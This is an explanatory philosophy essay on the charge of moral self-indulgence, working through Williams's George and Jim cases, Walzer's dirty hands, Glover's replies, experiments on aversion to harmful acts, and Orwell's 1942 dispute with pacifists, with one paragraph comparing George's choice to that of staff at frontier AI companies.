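# Moral self-indulgence and the charge of keeping one's hands clean

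## What the charge of keeping one's hands clean says

Moral self-indulgence means acting from concern for one's own virtue or self-image when one should be acting from concern for other people. Critics usually bring the charge against someone who refuses to take part in something wrong while others suffer as a result, and they say he is keeping his hands clean. People who do take part and then feel guilty face a related charge, that their guilt is about themselves and that they feel it instead of doing anything. Much of the philosophical argument about both charges goes back to two invented cases.

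The cases appear in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarianism is roughly the view that the right act is whichever one leads to the most happiness overall.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he says the laboratory will carry on without George, and the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and will probably push the research along with more zeal. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's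 wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town where soldiers have tied twenty Indians against a wall. The captain is about to have these randomly chosen inhabitants killed as a warning to protesters. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering anyone, and the captives are begging him to accept.

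Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. He himself thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though he doubted that it was obvious even for Jim. So he was not defending refusal as such. The stakes also differ considerably. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die, all of them standing in front of him. If George refuses, his family goes without an income and a weapons programme moves somewhat faster, with victims who may never exist. Williams also admitted that the cases leave things out. George's excludes other courses he might take, and Jim's doesn't explain how he got into the situation.

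### The refuser and the guilty insider

If George turns the job down, a critic can point out that his conscience is clear, but his children are worse off and the weapons are being developed faster than if he had taken it. The critic accuses him of putting his own purity ahead of other people's welfare. Williams (1981), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, says the critic sees in the refuser "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue", a phrase he took from the philosopher Jonathan Glover.

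Now suppose he takes the job and feels terrible about it. He took it because he would push the research less keenly than the other man. If he does competent chemistry all day and spends his evenings on remorse, the remorse does not help anyone the weapons might kill, and a critic can say that he is attending to his own guilt when he could be slowing the work down. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) describes the same figure in public life, a "suffering servant" who lies and sends others to their deaths with a heavy heart, and who tells everyone that they cannot know how much he suffers for doing his duty. Walzer agrees that they cannot, because the man himself decides how much he suffers. Walzer suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy, but concedes that the suspicion is often mistaken.

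George could face one accusation or the other whether he refuses the job or takes it, but his critics would want different things from him. Someone who criticises his refusal wants him to work in the laboratory. If he takes the job and feels guilty, someone who criticises his guilt may have no view on whether he should be there, but wants to know what he is doing about it now that he is.

### Negative responsibility and integrity

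The complaint that others suffer for George's refusal depends on holding him responsible for what other people go on to do. Utilitarians hold him fully responsible. As consequentialists, they judge an act by how good or bad a state of the world it leads to, whether the bad part comes about through George or through his rival. Williams called the resulting doctrine negative responsibility. It holds that a person is just as responsible for what he allows or fails to prevent as for what he does in the everyday sense. In Williams's schematic version, if an agent knows that doing X will lead to outcome O1 and that not doing X will lead to a worse outcome, O2, then he is responsible for O2 if he voluntarily refrains from X. For Jim, X is shooting one captive, O1 is one death and O2 is twenty. The doctrine makes Jim responsible for the twenty deaths if he refuses, even though Pedro would fire the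 shots.

Williams granted part of this. Relatives of the dead could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the killings. But Williams denied that Jim would have made them happen. Jim's refusal would leave the captain and Pedro free to act on their own intentions, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim that he had no alternative. Williams based this point on the difference between one person's projects and another's, not on a general distinction between acting and failing to act, which he thought too unclear to rely on in very hard cases.

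A critic doesn't need the full doctrine. Anyone who thinks people bear *some* responsibility for a disaster they could have stopped can object to Jim's refusal to shoot. This weaker principle gives much less reason to object to George's refusal, since by taking the laboratory job he could only keep the research from going somewhat faster. That may be one reason so many readers who think Jim should shoot hesitate to say George should take the job.

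Williams argued that utilitarians leave out integrity. A person shows integrity when he acts from the dispositions and motives that are most deeply his own. These can include a commitment around which he has built his life, such as opposition to chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian will readily count George's distress at abandoning this commitment as a harm, judge the harm small, and ask him to set the commitment aside because, given a rival's plans, doing so leads to the best result. Williams thought this demand absurd because it turns George into a channel through which everyone's projects flow towards the best result, and cuts him off from his own convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) presents much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people in this way from what they value most.

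None of this means that integrity overrides all other considerations. Williams observed that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, but that the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's.

### A wrong act, a bad motive, a vain man

Someone who accuses George of keeping his hands clean is usually claiming that he ought to have taken the job, that he refused it from a bad motive, and that he is vain. With small changes to the story, some of these claims can be true without the others.

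If the utilitarians are right about what George should do, and he refuses because he keeps thinking about what nerve gas does to people, he does the wrong thing. But his mind is on the victims throughout, and nobody who knows him would call him vain. He is mistaken about how best to protect them.

Suppose instead that Williams is right and George should refuse the job. This time George hardly thinks about poison gas. He has just had dinner with an old teacher he reveres, and he refuses because he doesn't want to see himself as the student who sold out. That is a poor motive for a right act, but it need not make him a vain man if he usually gives little thought to his self-image.

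A person can be vain without having the other two faults. George might have admired his own principles for years and brought them up at parties. But when the offer arrives, the thought of the victims shocks him into forgetting about himself, and he declines for their sake. If declining was right, he is still vain even though his act and his motive are both good.

The three claims need different evidence. To show that George chose wrongly, a critic has to argue about the laboratory, the rival, the children, and whatever duties bear on weapons work. To show a bad motive, he has to find out what moved George on this occasion, and to show vanity, he needs to know something about the rest of George's life. In ordinary argument, people tend to establish at most that the choice was wrong, and they assume the other two claims. Williams insisted that to charge someone with self-indulgence is to attribute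 a particular kind of motive to him. If the charge meant only that someone had knowingly acted against utility for moral reasons, he argued, it would add nothing to the utilitarian's original complaint.

An agent can also act wrongly without deserving blame. On a utilitarian account, the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best, and an agent may miss it even if he chooses as well as anyone could with his information. If George takes the job to keep out a zealot who would have been very lazy, he acts wrongly, but nobody should blame him.

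Williams had doubts about how cleanly act and character separate over the long run. Suppose it is good that some people are revolted by poison gas, and George, who is one of them, turns down a job that he should take according to a utilitarian calculation. A utilitarian can call the refusal wrong. But since he is glad that people have this revulsion, he cannot mean that George deliberated badly for the sort of man he is, or that parents should raise children without it. He has to say that he wants the world to contain people who will sometimes give the wrong answer. That is coherent, but it makes "you chose wrongly" a much milder criticism than the person who accuses George of preening meant.

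### Dirty hands in politics

The American political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He applied it to a politician who does exactly the right thing in utilitarian terms but is still guilty of a moral wrong for doing it. Philosophers use the phrase in this specific sense rather than for any involvement in something bad.

In one of Walzer's two cases, a decent candidate can win an election he ought to win only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer, over school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate puts off his aides whenever they mention the deal and refuses to work out what it would do for the campaign. If he is reluctant only because the thought of bargaining with this man makes him feel unclean, Walzer says, his reluctance is not very interesting. But he may have reasons for it. Some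 of his supporters may back him precisely because they think he does not make such deals. He may suspect that he is tempted more for the sake of his career than for the cause. Or he may just think the deal dishonest, and corrupting for everyone involved. Walzer still hopes he will make the deal, and wants him in particular to make it because he has these scruples. Walzer thinks the candidate will believe afterwards that he is guilty, and will be right.

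This looks like a contradiction to many philosophers because it seems to make one act both right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reports Kai Nielsen's reply that such an agent faces two evils and should choose the lesser, and that he may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. If Nielsen is right, an insider who chose the lesser evil is mistaken in thinking himself guilty. A critic can object only to what the insider does with his guilt if Walzer is right, because the guilt is then accurate.

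According to the entry, Walzer later narrowed his view, allowing dirty hands only where the survival of a whole community is at stake. A deal over school contracts would not meet that condition. The entry also describes Jennifer Rubenstein's suggestion that some agents have "spattered" hands. Her example is aid agencies whose food and medicine armed groups exploit. The agencies contribute to harm that others inflict, but they don't intend it. George would be somewhere between the aid worker and the candidate, because other people would use the weapons, but the research he objects to would be his own daily work.

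Williams distinguished the political problem from his own for two reasons. Citizens and supporters trust a politician to bring about results, and those results can be known to involve unpleasant acts. He also works in a setting, above all in international affairs, that moral expectations structure less than they do most of settled life. One can therefore ask whether a politician's private moral judgement should count at all, a question that does not arise for George, whose problem is what his moral judgement should be. Walzer's treatment fits this fairly well, although he allowed that people can get their hands dirty in private life too. His candidate deserves the jibe about clean hands because he chose to run, and so committed himself to trying to win. Walzer thought that private people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, and George, who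 has promised nobody anything, can claim that right.

People at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI systems, now face a choice like George's, as do people thinking of joining one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in public over the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two senior colleagues who stayed had endorsed some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quoted Coxon's explanation of why people at Anthropic who believe this go on building AI. He said staff there believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves, which is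 close to the older chemist's argument. It is hard to say how many employees hold both beliefs. Nolan counts more than 1,300 at the frontier companies who signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, but one can sign that without sharing Hubinger's estimate. Some who are worried have stayed to press their employers from inside. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, the best researchers are scarce enough to have great leverage over the companies. George did not have this leverage, because he had only one offer and someone else was ready to take the job.

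## The utilitarian charge that moral reluctance is squeamishness

Utilitarians who want Jim to shoot have to say something about how badly he does not want to. One answer is that he is squeamish, meaning that his reluctance comes from a feeling and that no good reason stands behind it. The argument goes like this:

1. The man Jim would shoot is going to die anyway, and the other nineteen will live only if Jim shoots. So refusing does none of the captives any good.
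2. That leaves only Jim's own feelings to count against shooting, such as his horror at the time and his guilt afterwards.
3. These feelings are bad for Jim, and they matter exactly as much as the same amount of misery in anyone else.
4. A good person does not let nineteen people die to spare himself that much misery.

Something close to this applies to George, although his rival would have to look for other work if George took the job.

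Smart lays the basis for the charge in his half of the book by Smart and Williams. He argues that anyone who keeps to a rule of duty when breaking it would prevent suffering is open to a charge of "heartlessness", and he suspects some of these people of "rule worship". He says the same of utilitarians who stick to generally useful rules. He asks why, if they value a rule because it makes people happier, they would follow it when they know it won't. Jim might say that one must never kill an innocent man, and Smart would want to know what the rule is for if following it means that nineteen more innocent people die.

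Smart doesn't claim to prove any of this. He thinks a person's ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he appeals to what he calls generalized benevolence, the disposition to seek happiness for all mankind, which he expects to find in anyone worth arguing with. He admits that someone who believes we can simply see that certain duties are binding could regard the suffering as irrelevant. But Jim presumably cares about the captives, so the appeal should have some force with him.

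### What Jim's distress weighs

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of the twenty captives would otherwise have thirty good years left. The captives lose 20 × 30 = 600 good years between them if Jim refuses, and 30 if he shoots one. Suppose also that shooting would haunt Jim so badly that each of his remaining forty years would be only half as good, which is a loss of 20 good years. Even if he would feel nothing about the twenty deaths after refusing, an assumption that favors refusing, the total loss is 30 + 20 = 50 good years if he shoots and 600 if he refuses.

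Shooting saves 570 good years among the captives. Jim's distress offsets 20 of them, or about 3.5 per cent. If the shooting made the rest of his life worthless, he would lose 40. His feelings could justify a refusal only if they made him lose more than 570 good years, over fourteen times as many as he has left.

Jim's distress can settle the matter only when the loss of life is nearly equal on each side. Suppose the captain has one prisoner, and Pedro will shoot him if Jim doesn't. Thirty years are lost either way, so the 20 for Jim's distress decide the matter, and he should refuse. Most people would agree that he should, but not because he would feel bad afterwards. If Jim could take a pill that removed the distress, the totals would be equal, and a utilitarian would have no reason to care whether Jim or Pedro fired the shot. Many readers will suspect that the calculation has left something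 out.

George's feelings could count for more, because less is at stake. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams’s Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, notes that the utilitarian advice to take the job assumes the work won't depress George so much that he and his family end up suffering more.

### Where Glover allows refusal

Jonathan Glover, from whom Williams took the phrase about a possessive attitude to one's virtue, brought the charge in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He starts with a scientist who, much like George, thinks it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover is uneasy about this excuse because it would also cover a hired killer or the man who runs the gas chamber, since somebody will always take those jobs. Still, he thinks the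 excuse is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by the difference they make, as he largely does himself. He spends much of the paper looking for reasons for refusing that such a person can accept.

Glover distinguishes two situations in which people excuse themselves by saying that their own contribution is too small to matter. An election has an absolute threshold. If a candidate needs 1,001 votes, the 999th has no effect on who wins unless enough others follow. A power shortage has what Glover calls a discrimination threshold, the point at which people would notice a difference. Someone who leaves a heater on when everybody has been asked to save electricity may lengthen the whole community's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody can notice that, but it is real, and it adds to the effects of what other people do.

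Glover argues that harms too small to notice still count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like mine together make a noticeable difference, I am responsible for a hundredth of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. He is inclined to make an exception where the small amounts never add up to anything noticeable, as when only one person in the country ignores a request to save power.

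Under this principle, a chemist can't excuse himself by saying he is one of hundreds at the laboratory. The principle is much weaker against the excuse that a replacement is waiting, because the same harm would then happen without him.

Glover turns to side effects for that excuse. A scientist who declines the weapons job may find more useful research to do, whereas the person who gets it instead might never have done anything useful with his freedom. A refusal on principle can make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues. It also lets the refuser campaign against people who accept such jobs, without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job may also change the scientist. Glover imagines one who accepts and then works as slowly as he can without losing his post. He has to deceive people constantly, and he may find it hard to keep the habit out of the rest of his life. If the work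 also makes him disgusted with himself, he may lose the self-respect he needs to behave well at all. The agent's feelings count for more here than they did in the calculation about Jim, because they affect how he later treats others.

Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. When a small party gains votes, it looks more electable and gains more. One scientist's refusal might similarly encourage others to refuse. But people usually can't predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

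Glover doesn't think these considerations always favour refusing. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to keep and can't find other work, the considerations may be too weak to outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Glover also rejects the argument that the scientist should refuse because of what would happen if everyone took such jobs. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the argument must describe the act fully, as taking such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. If everyone did that, the results would be much the same as when one person does it.

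Reasoning like this could be dangerous if people in general adopted it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of class notes on the paper, describes the danger as people rationalising all sorts of terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. Glover is more hopeful about ordinary people. He had seen an anti-litter poster that showed each falling scrap of paper saying that it would make no difference by itself, and he thought people with no interest in philosophy got the point. But he also accepts that a consistent morality might require someone to practise parts of it in secret, which makes it harder for George to know whether to accept such reasoning from a man offering him a job.

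### The Solzhenitsyn principle

In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave man can refuse to take part in lies. The lie may come into the world and even rule it, he said, but not through him. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle. Someone who holds it can agree with a utilitarian about which outcomes are bad, but he refuses to bring one about himself, even if somebody else then causes the same outcome or a worse one.

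Glover objects that others will probably suffer so that such a person can keep his hands clean. He says that someone who ranks his own feelings or purity of character so high shows himself too much consideration. He illustrates the possessive attitude with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a burning lake. Her one good deed in life was to give a beggar an onion, so her guardian angel holds out the onion and starts to pull her to safety. When other sinners grab hold of her to get out as well, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks and she falls back in.

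The old woman is a poor match for Jim, though, because she could have let the others hold on, kept quiet and been saved with them, whereas Jim would have to kill someone. Glover seems to see that not everyone who refuses is like her. If Jim said that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a splendid trait that had too strong a hold on him. He compares Jim to the old woman only if Jim explains that he read an interesting article by Bernard Williams before coming to South America, and therefore knows that he should preserve his integrity even if nineteen people die as a result.

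Glover suggests that people find the principle attractive partly because they confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire someone's revulsion at killing and still think it led him to the wrong decision. Glover thinks the consequences of Solzhenitsyn's own defiance probably justified the risk, so even a strict consequentialist can applaud it. The same defence isn't available to Jim, because he has no one to inspire except the captives.

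### Williams's reply

Williams had already considered the charge in 1973, as self-indulgent squeamishness. He allowed that it could be unsettling, but argued that it has force only for someone who already sees the situation in strictly utilitarian terms. Anyone else will regard Jim's unpleasant feelings as expressing the thought that accepting the captain's offer would be wrong.

The trouble is in step 2 of the argument, which says that only Jim's feelings are left to count against shooting. If Jim is right that it is wrong to shoot an innocent man even here, then the wrongness counts against it, and his horror is how he registers that wrongness. Similarly, a juror appalled at the thought of convicting an innocent man does not count her own discomfort as a reason to acquit him. If Jim is mistaken, perhaps his horror is just an unpleasant experience to weigh against nineteen lives. But a critic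 has to show that Jim is mistaken before treating his horror this way, and can't show it by calling him squeamish.

In a passage Venkatesh quotes, Williams writes that to see our moral feelings in a purely utilitarian way is to see them as "happenings outside of one's moral self", and that someone who does this has lost his integrity.

One of Glover's answers is that a person can revise a moral reaction without losing his integrity. Someone who hears about experiments on animals may feel strong revulsion, think about what the experiments do for medicine, and decide that his first reaction was exaggerated. Glover is right about this, but Williams could agree and still reject the sum above. The person in the example corrects one moral reaction by thinking about other things he cares about. He doesn't measure how unpleasant his revulsion is and weigh that against the benefits, as the sum did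 with Jim's distress.

Glover also doubts that anyone can easily tell moral feelings from other feelings. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the guilt. Yet it may feel exactly like a believer's. So the intensity or quality of Jim's horror can't show that he has seen something true. But the atheist can ignore his guilt because he no longer believes that missing church is wrong, whereas Jim still believes that it is wrong to kill the man in front of him. A utilitarian would have to persuade Jim to give up that belief or accept that something else outweighs it.

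Glover's last objection is to the Solzhenitsyn principle itself, which he says depends on the doctrine that doing something with foreseeable bad results is worse than deliberately holding back when the results will be just as bad. In the version with one prisoner, the principle implies that it is much worse for Jim to shoot him than to refuse and let Pedro do it. Glover is sceptical about the usual arguments for the doctrine, and if he is right, much of Jim's reluctance loses its support. But Williams based the difference on whose projects lead to the killing, and that argument needs a separate answer.

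A utilitarian can also drop the word "squeamish" and talk to Jim about the captives, relying on the benevolence that Smart expected to find in everyone. Jim doesn't have to be a utilitarian to be moved by that. Venkatesh reports a related argument by Elizabeth Ashford, that any plausible moral theory will require people to set aside their deepest commitments in an emergency. Jim is certainly in one. This is a much better argument than the charge of squeamishness, and Williams, who thought Jim should probably shoot, must have felt something like it. It accepts Jim's horror as a reason not to shoot, but holds that there is a stronger reason to shoot.

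### Experiments on aversion to the act

Some psychologists have tried to find out whether people who are reluctant to harm someone are upset by what happens to the victim (outcome aversion) or by performing the act (action aversion). If the reluctance is mostly action aversion, a utilitarian may feel vindicated, because Jim's horror would have less to do with the captive than Jim supposes.

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues had people carry out pretend violence. They brought a hammer down on a pipe that covered an experimenter's shin under a false trouser leg, and a rock down on a rubber hand. They fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Everyone knew that the acts were harmless. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar movements with no violent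 meaning, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how far each person's blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. While people waited for the act, the measure rose by an average of 75 among those about to perform the violence, 34 among those about to watch it, and 29 in the third group.

Those who acted reacted more strongly than those who watched, although both groups should have reacted about equally if only the thought of a victim upset them. That is reasonable evidence for a separate aversion to performing violent acts, but the study has weaknesses. The physical measurements excluded 34 of the 108 participants, mostly because of equipment faults, errors or implausible readings. On a questionnaire, people who performed the pretend violence reported no worse a mood than those who watched. People whose blood vessels tightened more were less willing to endorse harming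 one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people), but performing the pretend violence did not change the average answer.

In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how much it would upset them to do harmless things that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how much it would upset them to see someone in pain. They then asked how wrong it was to harm one person to save several others. Among 330 people, those with a stronger aversion of either kind tended to judge the harm more harshly, and the two correlations were about equal (0.35 and 0.34).

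Those people had answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so answering one set might have influenced their answers to the other. The researchers went back to 93 people who had judged such dilemmas two or three years before. Aversion to the acts still predicted their judgments (0.31), but aversion to seeing pain added almost nothing after controlling for aversion to the acts. In a third experiment, with 73 people answering each set of questions, the correlations were 0.49 for aversion to the acts and 0.15 for aversion to seeing pain, and the second could easily have been due to chance.

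People who condemn such killings may still care about the victims. Miller and colleagues point out that the dilemmas have victims on both sides, so someone who can't bear suffering may be just as upset about the several who will die as about the one, and the two reactions may cancel out. Their last experiment avoided this problem by using a single victim, a terminally ill man who asks to die. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill him in each of 23 ways, from giving him pills to shooting him in the head. A second group rated how much he would suffer, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act out each killing in a film. The suffering and upset ratings both strongly predicted how wrong people thought each method was (0.68 and 0.66), and together they accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation between methods. The suffering and upset ratings were largely unrelated to each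 other.

So both kinds of aversion seem to affect people's judgments. In their review of the field, *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) likewise argue that aversion to acts matters alongside empathy. Cushman co-authored all three papers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another study from his group.

Even if part of Jim's horror comes from holding a gun to a man's head and pulling the trigger, knowing where a feeling came from doesn't tell us whether it is mistaken. Cushman and colleagues describe one theory of how such aversions develop, in which children repeatedly see that hitting or pushing makes others cry, until the act itself feels bad. On that account, the feeling is a fairly good guide to which acts hurt people. It is misleading when an actor uses a rubber knife on stage, but Jim's gun is real and the man will die. Benevolence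 presumably has a causal history too, and Smart would not have given it up on learning that history.

The causal explanation would count against Jim's feeling if it showed that he was responding to something he thought irrelevant. Miller and colleagues mention unpublished work in which people's blood pressure rose more when they imagined pulling a pretend gun's trigger by hand than with a string. Jim would probably agree that a string makes no moral difference, and he could discount the part of his horror that comes from using his hand. But the researchers also describe a more abstract aversion to *doing* harm, whatever the movements involved, which is very close to the Solzhenitsyn principle. Their evidence for it is tentative. People more averse to violent-looking acts also tended to condemn harms caused indirectly, without physical force (a correlation of 0.31 among 96 people), but the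 link became marginal after adjustments for age, sex, religiosity and other factors.

George's work at a laboratory bench would not look violent. Cushman and colleagues warn that people may feel little aversion to acts of this sort, such as signing an order for torture or pressing the button that releases a bomb. If they are right, George's reluctance probably comes from thinking about what the weapons are for, not from a physical recoil from the work, and a critic who calls him squeamish has probably misdescribed him.

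## Orwell's charge that pacifists were objectively pro-fascist

In 1942 Britain had been at war with Nazi Germany for more than two years, and conscientious objectors had to justify themselves to a tribunal. George Orwell, who had served in a left-wing militia in the Spanish Civil War and was now broadcasting to India for the BBC, had little sympathy with pacifists. Stone (2016), in *George Orwell on politics and war*, reads him as thinking that they let squeamishness about violence distort their reasoning. A utilitarian might tell Jim much the same. But Orwell also made the worse accusation that pacifists were helping Hitler.

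Orwell made the accusation in *Partisan Review*, an American left-wing magazine to which he sent regular reports from London. In his *London Letter* (1942) for March–April, he wrote that there was no real answer to the charge that pacifism is "objectively pro-Fascist". Three opponents of the war wrote in to protest: the poet D. S. Savage, the anarchist editor George Woodcock, and the poet and novelist Alex Comfort. The magazine printed their letters that autumn, together with Orwell's reply, as *Pacifism and the War* (1942).

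### The argument and the sailors' food

Orwell thought his claim was elementary common sense. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. In a war between two sides, anyone who hampers one side's war effort helps the other.
2. British pacifists hamper Britain's war effort, so far as they have any effect at all.
3. They may hate fascism, but their motives don't change the effect.
4. Nobody in Britain can stand outside the war, so a person doesn't become neutral by declining to take part.

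If all this is right, pacifists help the fascists whether they want to or not, which is what Orwell meant by "objectively". He had given a shorter version of the argument earlier that year, in a reply to a reader in *From England* (1942), citing Lenin in support.

Orwell also had evidence about what the enemy wanted. Germany and Japan banned pacifist activity at home, where the penalty could be beheading, but did all they could to encourage it in Britain and America. The Germans ran a fake "freedom" radio station, and he could not tell its pacifist talks from those of the Peace Pledge Union, a British pacifist organisation. He reasoned that pacifist propaganda can work only in countries that allow some free speech, so on balance it helps dictatorships.

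Orwell also complained that pacifists ate food that British sailors risked their lives to bring them. He thought only people with money and security could imagine themselves above the struggle while doing so. Stone connects this with Kipling's line about people who mock the uniforms that guard them while they sleep. On this view, pacifists refuse to dirty their hands, rely on others for their safety, and then look down on those people.

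Eating the sailors' food is a different charge from helping Hitler, because someone can do it without doing anything for Germany, and at most he owes the sailors something. Savage had described his life in a letter that *Partisan Review* printed early in 1942. His tribunal had exempted him unconditionally, he refused all war work, and he was living close to starvation, with a vegetable garden, a goat and a few chickens. He still drew money from the Labour Exchange, though, and the Royal Navy protected him whether he liked it or not. According to Stone, pacifists could have escaped Orwell's complaint only by stepping outside the state, which they could not do. That seems to weaken the complaint, because it is hard to call a man a hypocrite for accepting protection he cannot refuse.

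Some objectors also met part of their obligation to the sailors who carried food. Savage wrote that tribunals had ordered artists, architects and accountants to dig ditches and reclaim fenland. He admitted that they were inefficient labourers, but any food grown on that land reduced the amount sailors had to carry.

### What the pacifists said

Savage replied that fascism was a way of organising society that any country could adopt. Its signs included the loss of individual and minority liberties, military discipline, and state pressure on what people wrote and thought, and he saw all of these growing in wartime Britain. Because the pacifist opposed them all, Savage argued, he might be the only genuine opponent of fascism. If Orwell only meant that pacifists were "objectively pro-German", then a German pacifist would have to be "objectively pro-British", which Savage thought puerile. He also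 said that Orwell judged pacifism as a politician would, by its programme and results, when it was a moral attitude that came from individual conscience. He thought the best way to defend democracy was to defend one's own concrete liberties.

Comfort turned the charge against Orwell. He wrote that Hitler had won his greatest victory in England by persuading the English that they could beat fascism only by imitating it. In his view, Orwell and his friends were therefore supporting a philosophy they genuinely detested. Comfort was using the same reasoning he objected to in Orwell, since he inferred what people supported from the effects of their actions, regardless of their feelings.

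Woodcock mostly defended *Now*, the review he edited, which Orwell had used as an example of fascists and pacifists writing side by side. He said that only two of its fifty or so contributors had even a reputation for fascist leanings. He then pointed out that Orwell had been a policeman for the British Empire and a contributor to the pacifist magazine *Adelphi*, and was now producing propaganda at the BBC "to fox the Indian masses".

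Savage and Comfort turned out to be wrong about Britain. Stone points out that total war did not produce a totalitarian state, and that the voters removed Churchill in 1945. Orwell had argued during the war that fighting fascism abroad need not bring it about at home, but he admitted in the summer of 1945 that he would never have imagined Britain fighting for almost six years and keeping its liberal tradition. In a *London Letter* (1945) he remarked that pacifists who called the country fascist were free to write and agitate, which contradicted their claim. Savage had also damaged his case by promising not to lift a finger for either side and then saying, a few lines later, that there would be "a profound justice" in a German victory.

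But Savage's point about the German pacifist doesn't depend on what happened to Britain. Orwell answered that of course such a man would be objectively pro-British. That is consistent, but it shows how little the phrase means, since a German who risked beheading to speak against the war might have loathed the British Empire.

### How much a refusal hinders

If a war can end only in victory for one side, anything that makes a British victory a millionth less likely makes a German victory a millionth more likely. Glover's example of bandits who each take one bean from each bowl shows why the smallness of the effect is no excuse. So the first premise is fairly sound, at least when nobody expects a negotiated peace.

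The second premise is much weaker. A pacifist hampers the war effort only if his pacifism leaves it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Savage mentions a physical disability that would have kept him out of the forces whatever he believed, so his refusal to fight did not deprive Britain of a soldier. Orwell was also too unhealthy for the regular army, and served in the Home Guard. Both men affected the war mainly through their civilian work and their writing. Orwell reported that most of the very young intelligentsia were against the war, but that this did not stop them from serving in the armed forces.

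The claim that a person hampers the war effort whenever he does less for it than he could would require something like the doctrine of negative responsibility. It would also imply that a munitions worker who takes Sunday off is objectively pro-fascist.

Orwell supported his claim that nobody can stay outside the war by quoting the saying "he that is not with me is against me". Hitler could have quoted it too, because Savage would not fight for Germany either, and by that standard he was against both sides. Orwell could reasonably have answered that Germany lost nothing when Savage stayed at home, since it could never have called on him. But then the argument depends on what each side loses, and Britain's army lost nothing by his absence either. Everyone in a country at war may have some effect on it, but it doesn't follow that everyone has taken a side.

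Orwell acknowledged in the spring letter that some of the people he was attacking might seem too insignificant to notice, but he wrote that in such a war one never knew which obscure person or half-mad theory would become important. This is a fair reason for keeping an eye on them, but it isn't evidence that they had helped anyone yet.

Two years later, Orwell considered the same sort of argument from the side of the accused. In June, in *As I Please* (Orwell 1944), his column for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, he complained that people used the phrase "playing into the hands of" to silence uncomfortable truths. He conceded that the accusation was often objectively true. Anyone who wrote truthfully about the London slums was liable to hear his words on Nazi radio a week later. "Pretend there are no slums?" he asked. He also thought that keeping quiet had done harm in the Spanish Civil War,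 when left-wing papers avoided discussing the quarrels on their own side and so failed to learn from them. If helping the enemy's broadcasters were enough to make someone pro-fascist, an honest reporter in the East End would count as pro-fascist.

### From effect to allegiance

Orwell's 1942 reply contains a good example of someone helping a side without supporting it. He said that British officials in India had cynically admitted that Gandhi was very useful to them because he kept the independence movement from using force. Nobody took this to mean that Gandhi supported British rule.

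Orwell was less careful with the English pacifists. He began by saying that they helped the fascists whatever they felt. By the next page he was objecting to the "intellectual cowardice" of people who were "objectively and to some extent emotionally pro-Fascist" and would not admit it. We can't infer someone's emotions from whether he hampers the war effort, so the claim about emotions needed separate evidence. Orwell had some from Comfort, who had written to the magazine *Horizon* that only complete military defeat had any chance of restoring the common stability of literature. Orwell took this as hoping for a Nazi victory for the sake of the arts. That reading may be harsh, but it is based on what Comfort said. Comfort's letter gives no reason to suspect fascist sympathies in the farm boy Savage met at his tribunal, who "just knew" that war was wrong.

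Orwell was careless in this way about the critic Julian Symons, claiming in the spring that he wrote "in a vaguely Fascist strain". Woodcock protested that Symons had always been an anti-fascist and that the article in question was Marxist in tendency. In a 1945 letter to *Partisan Review*, Orwell withdrew the remark as quite unjustified and said he had based it on a single article, which he had probably misunderstood.

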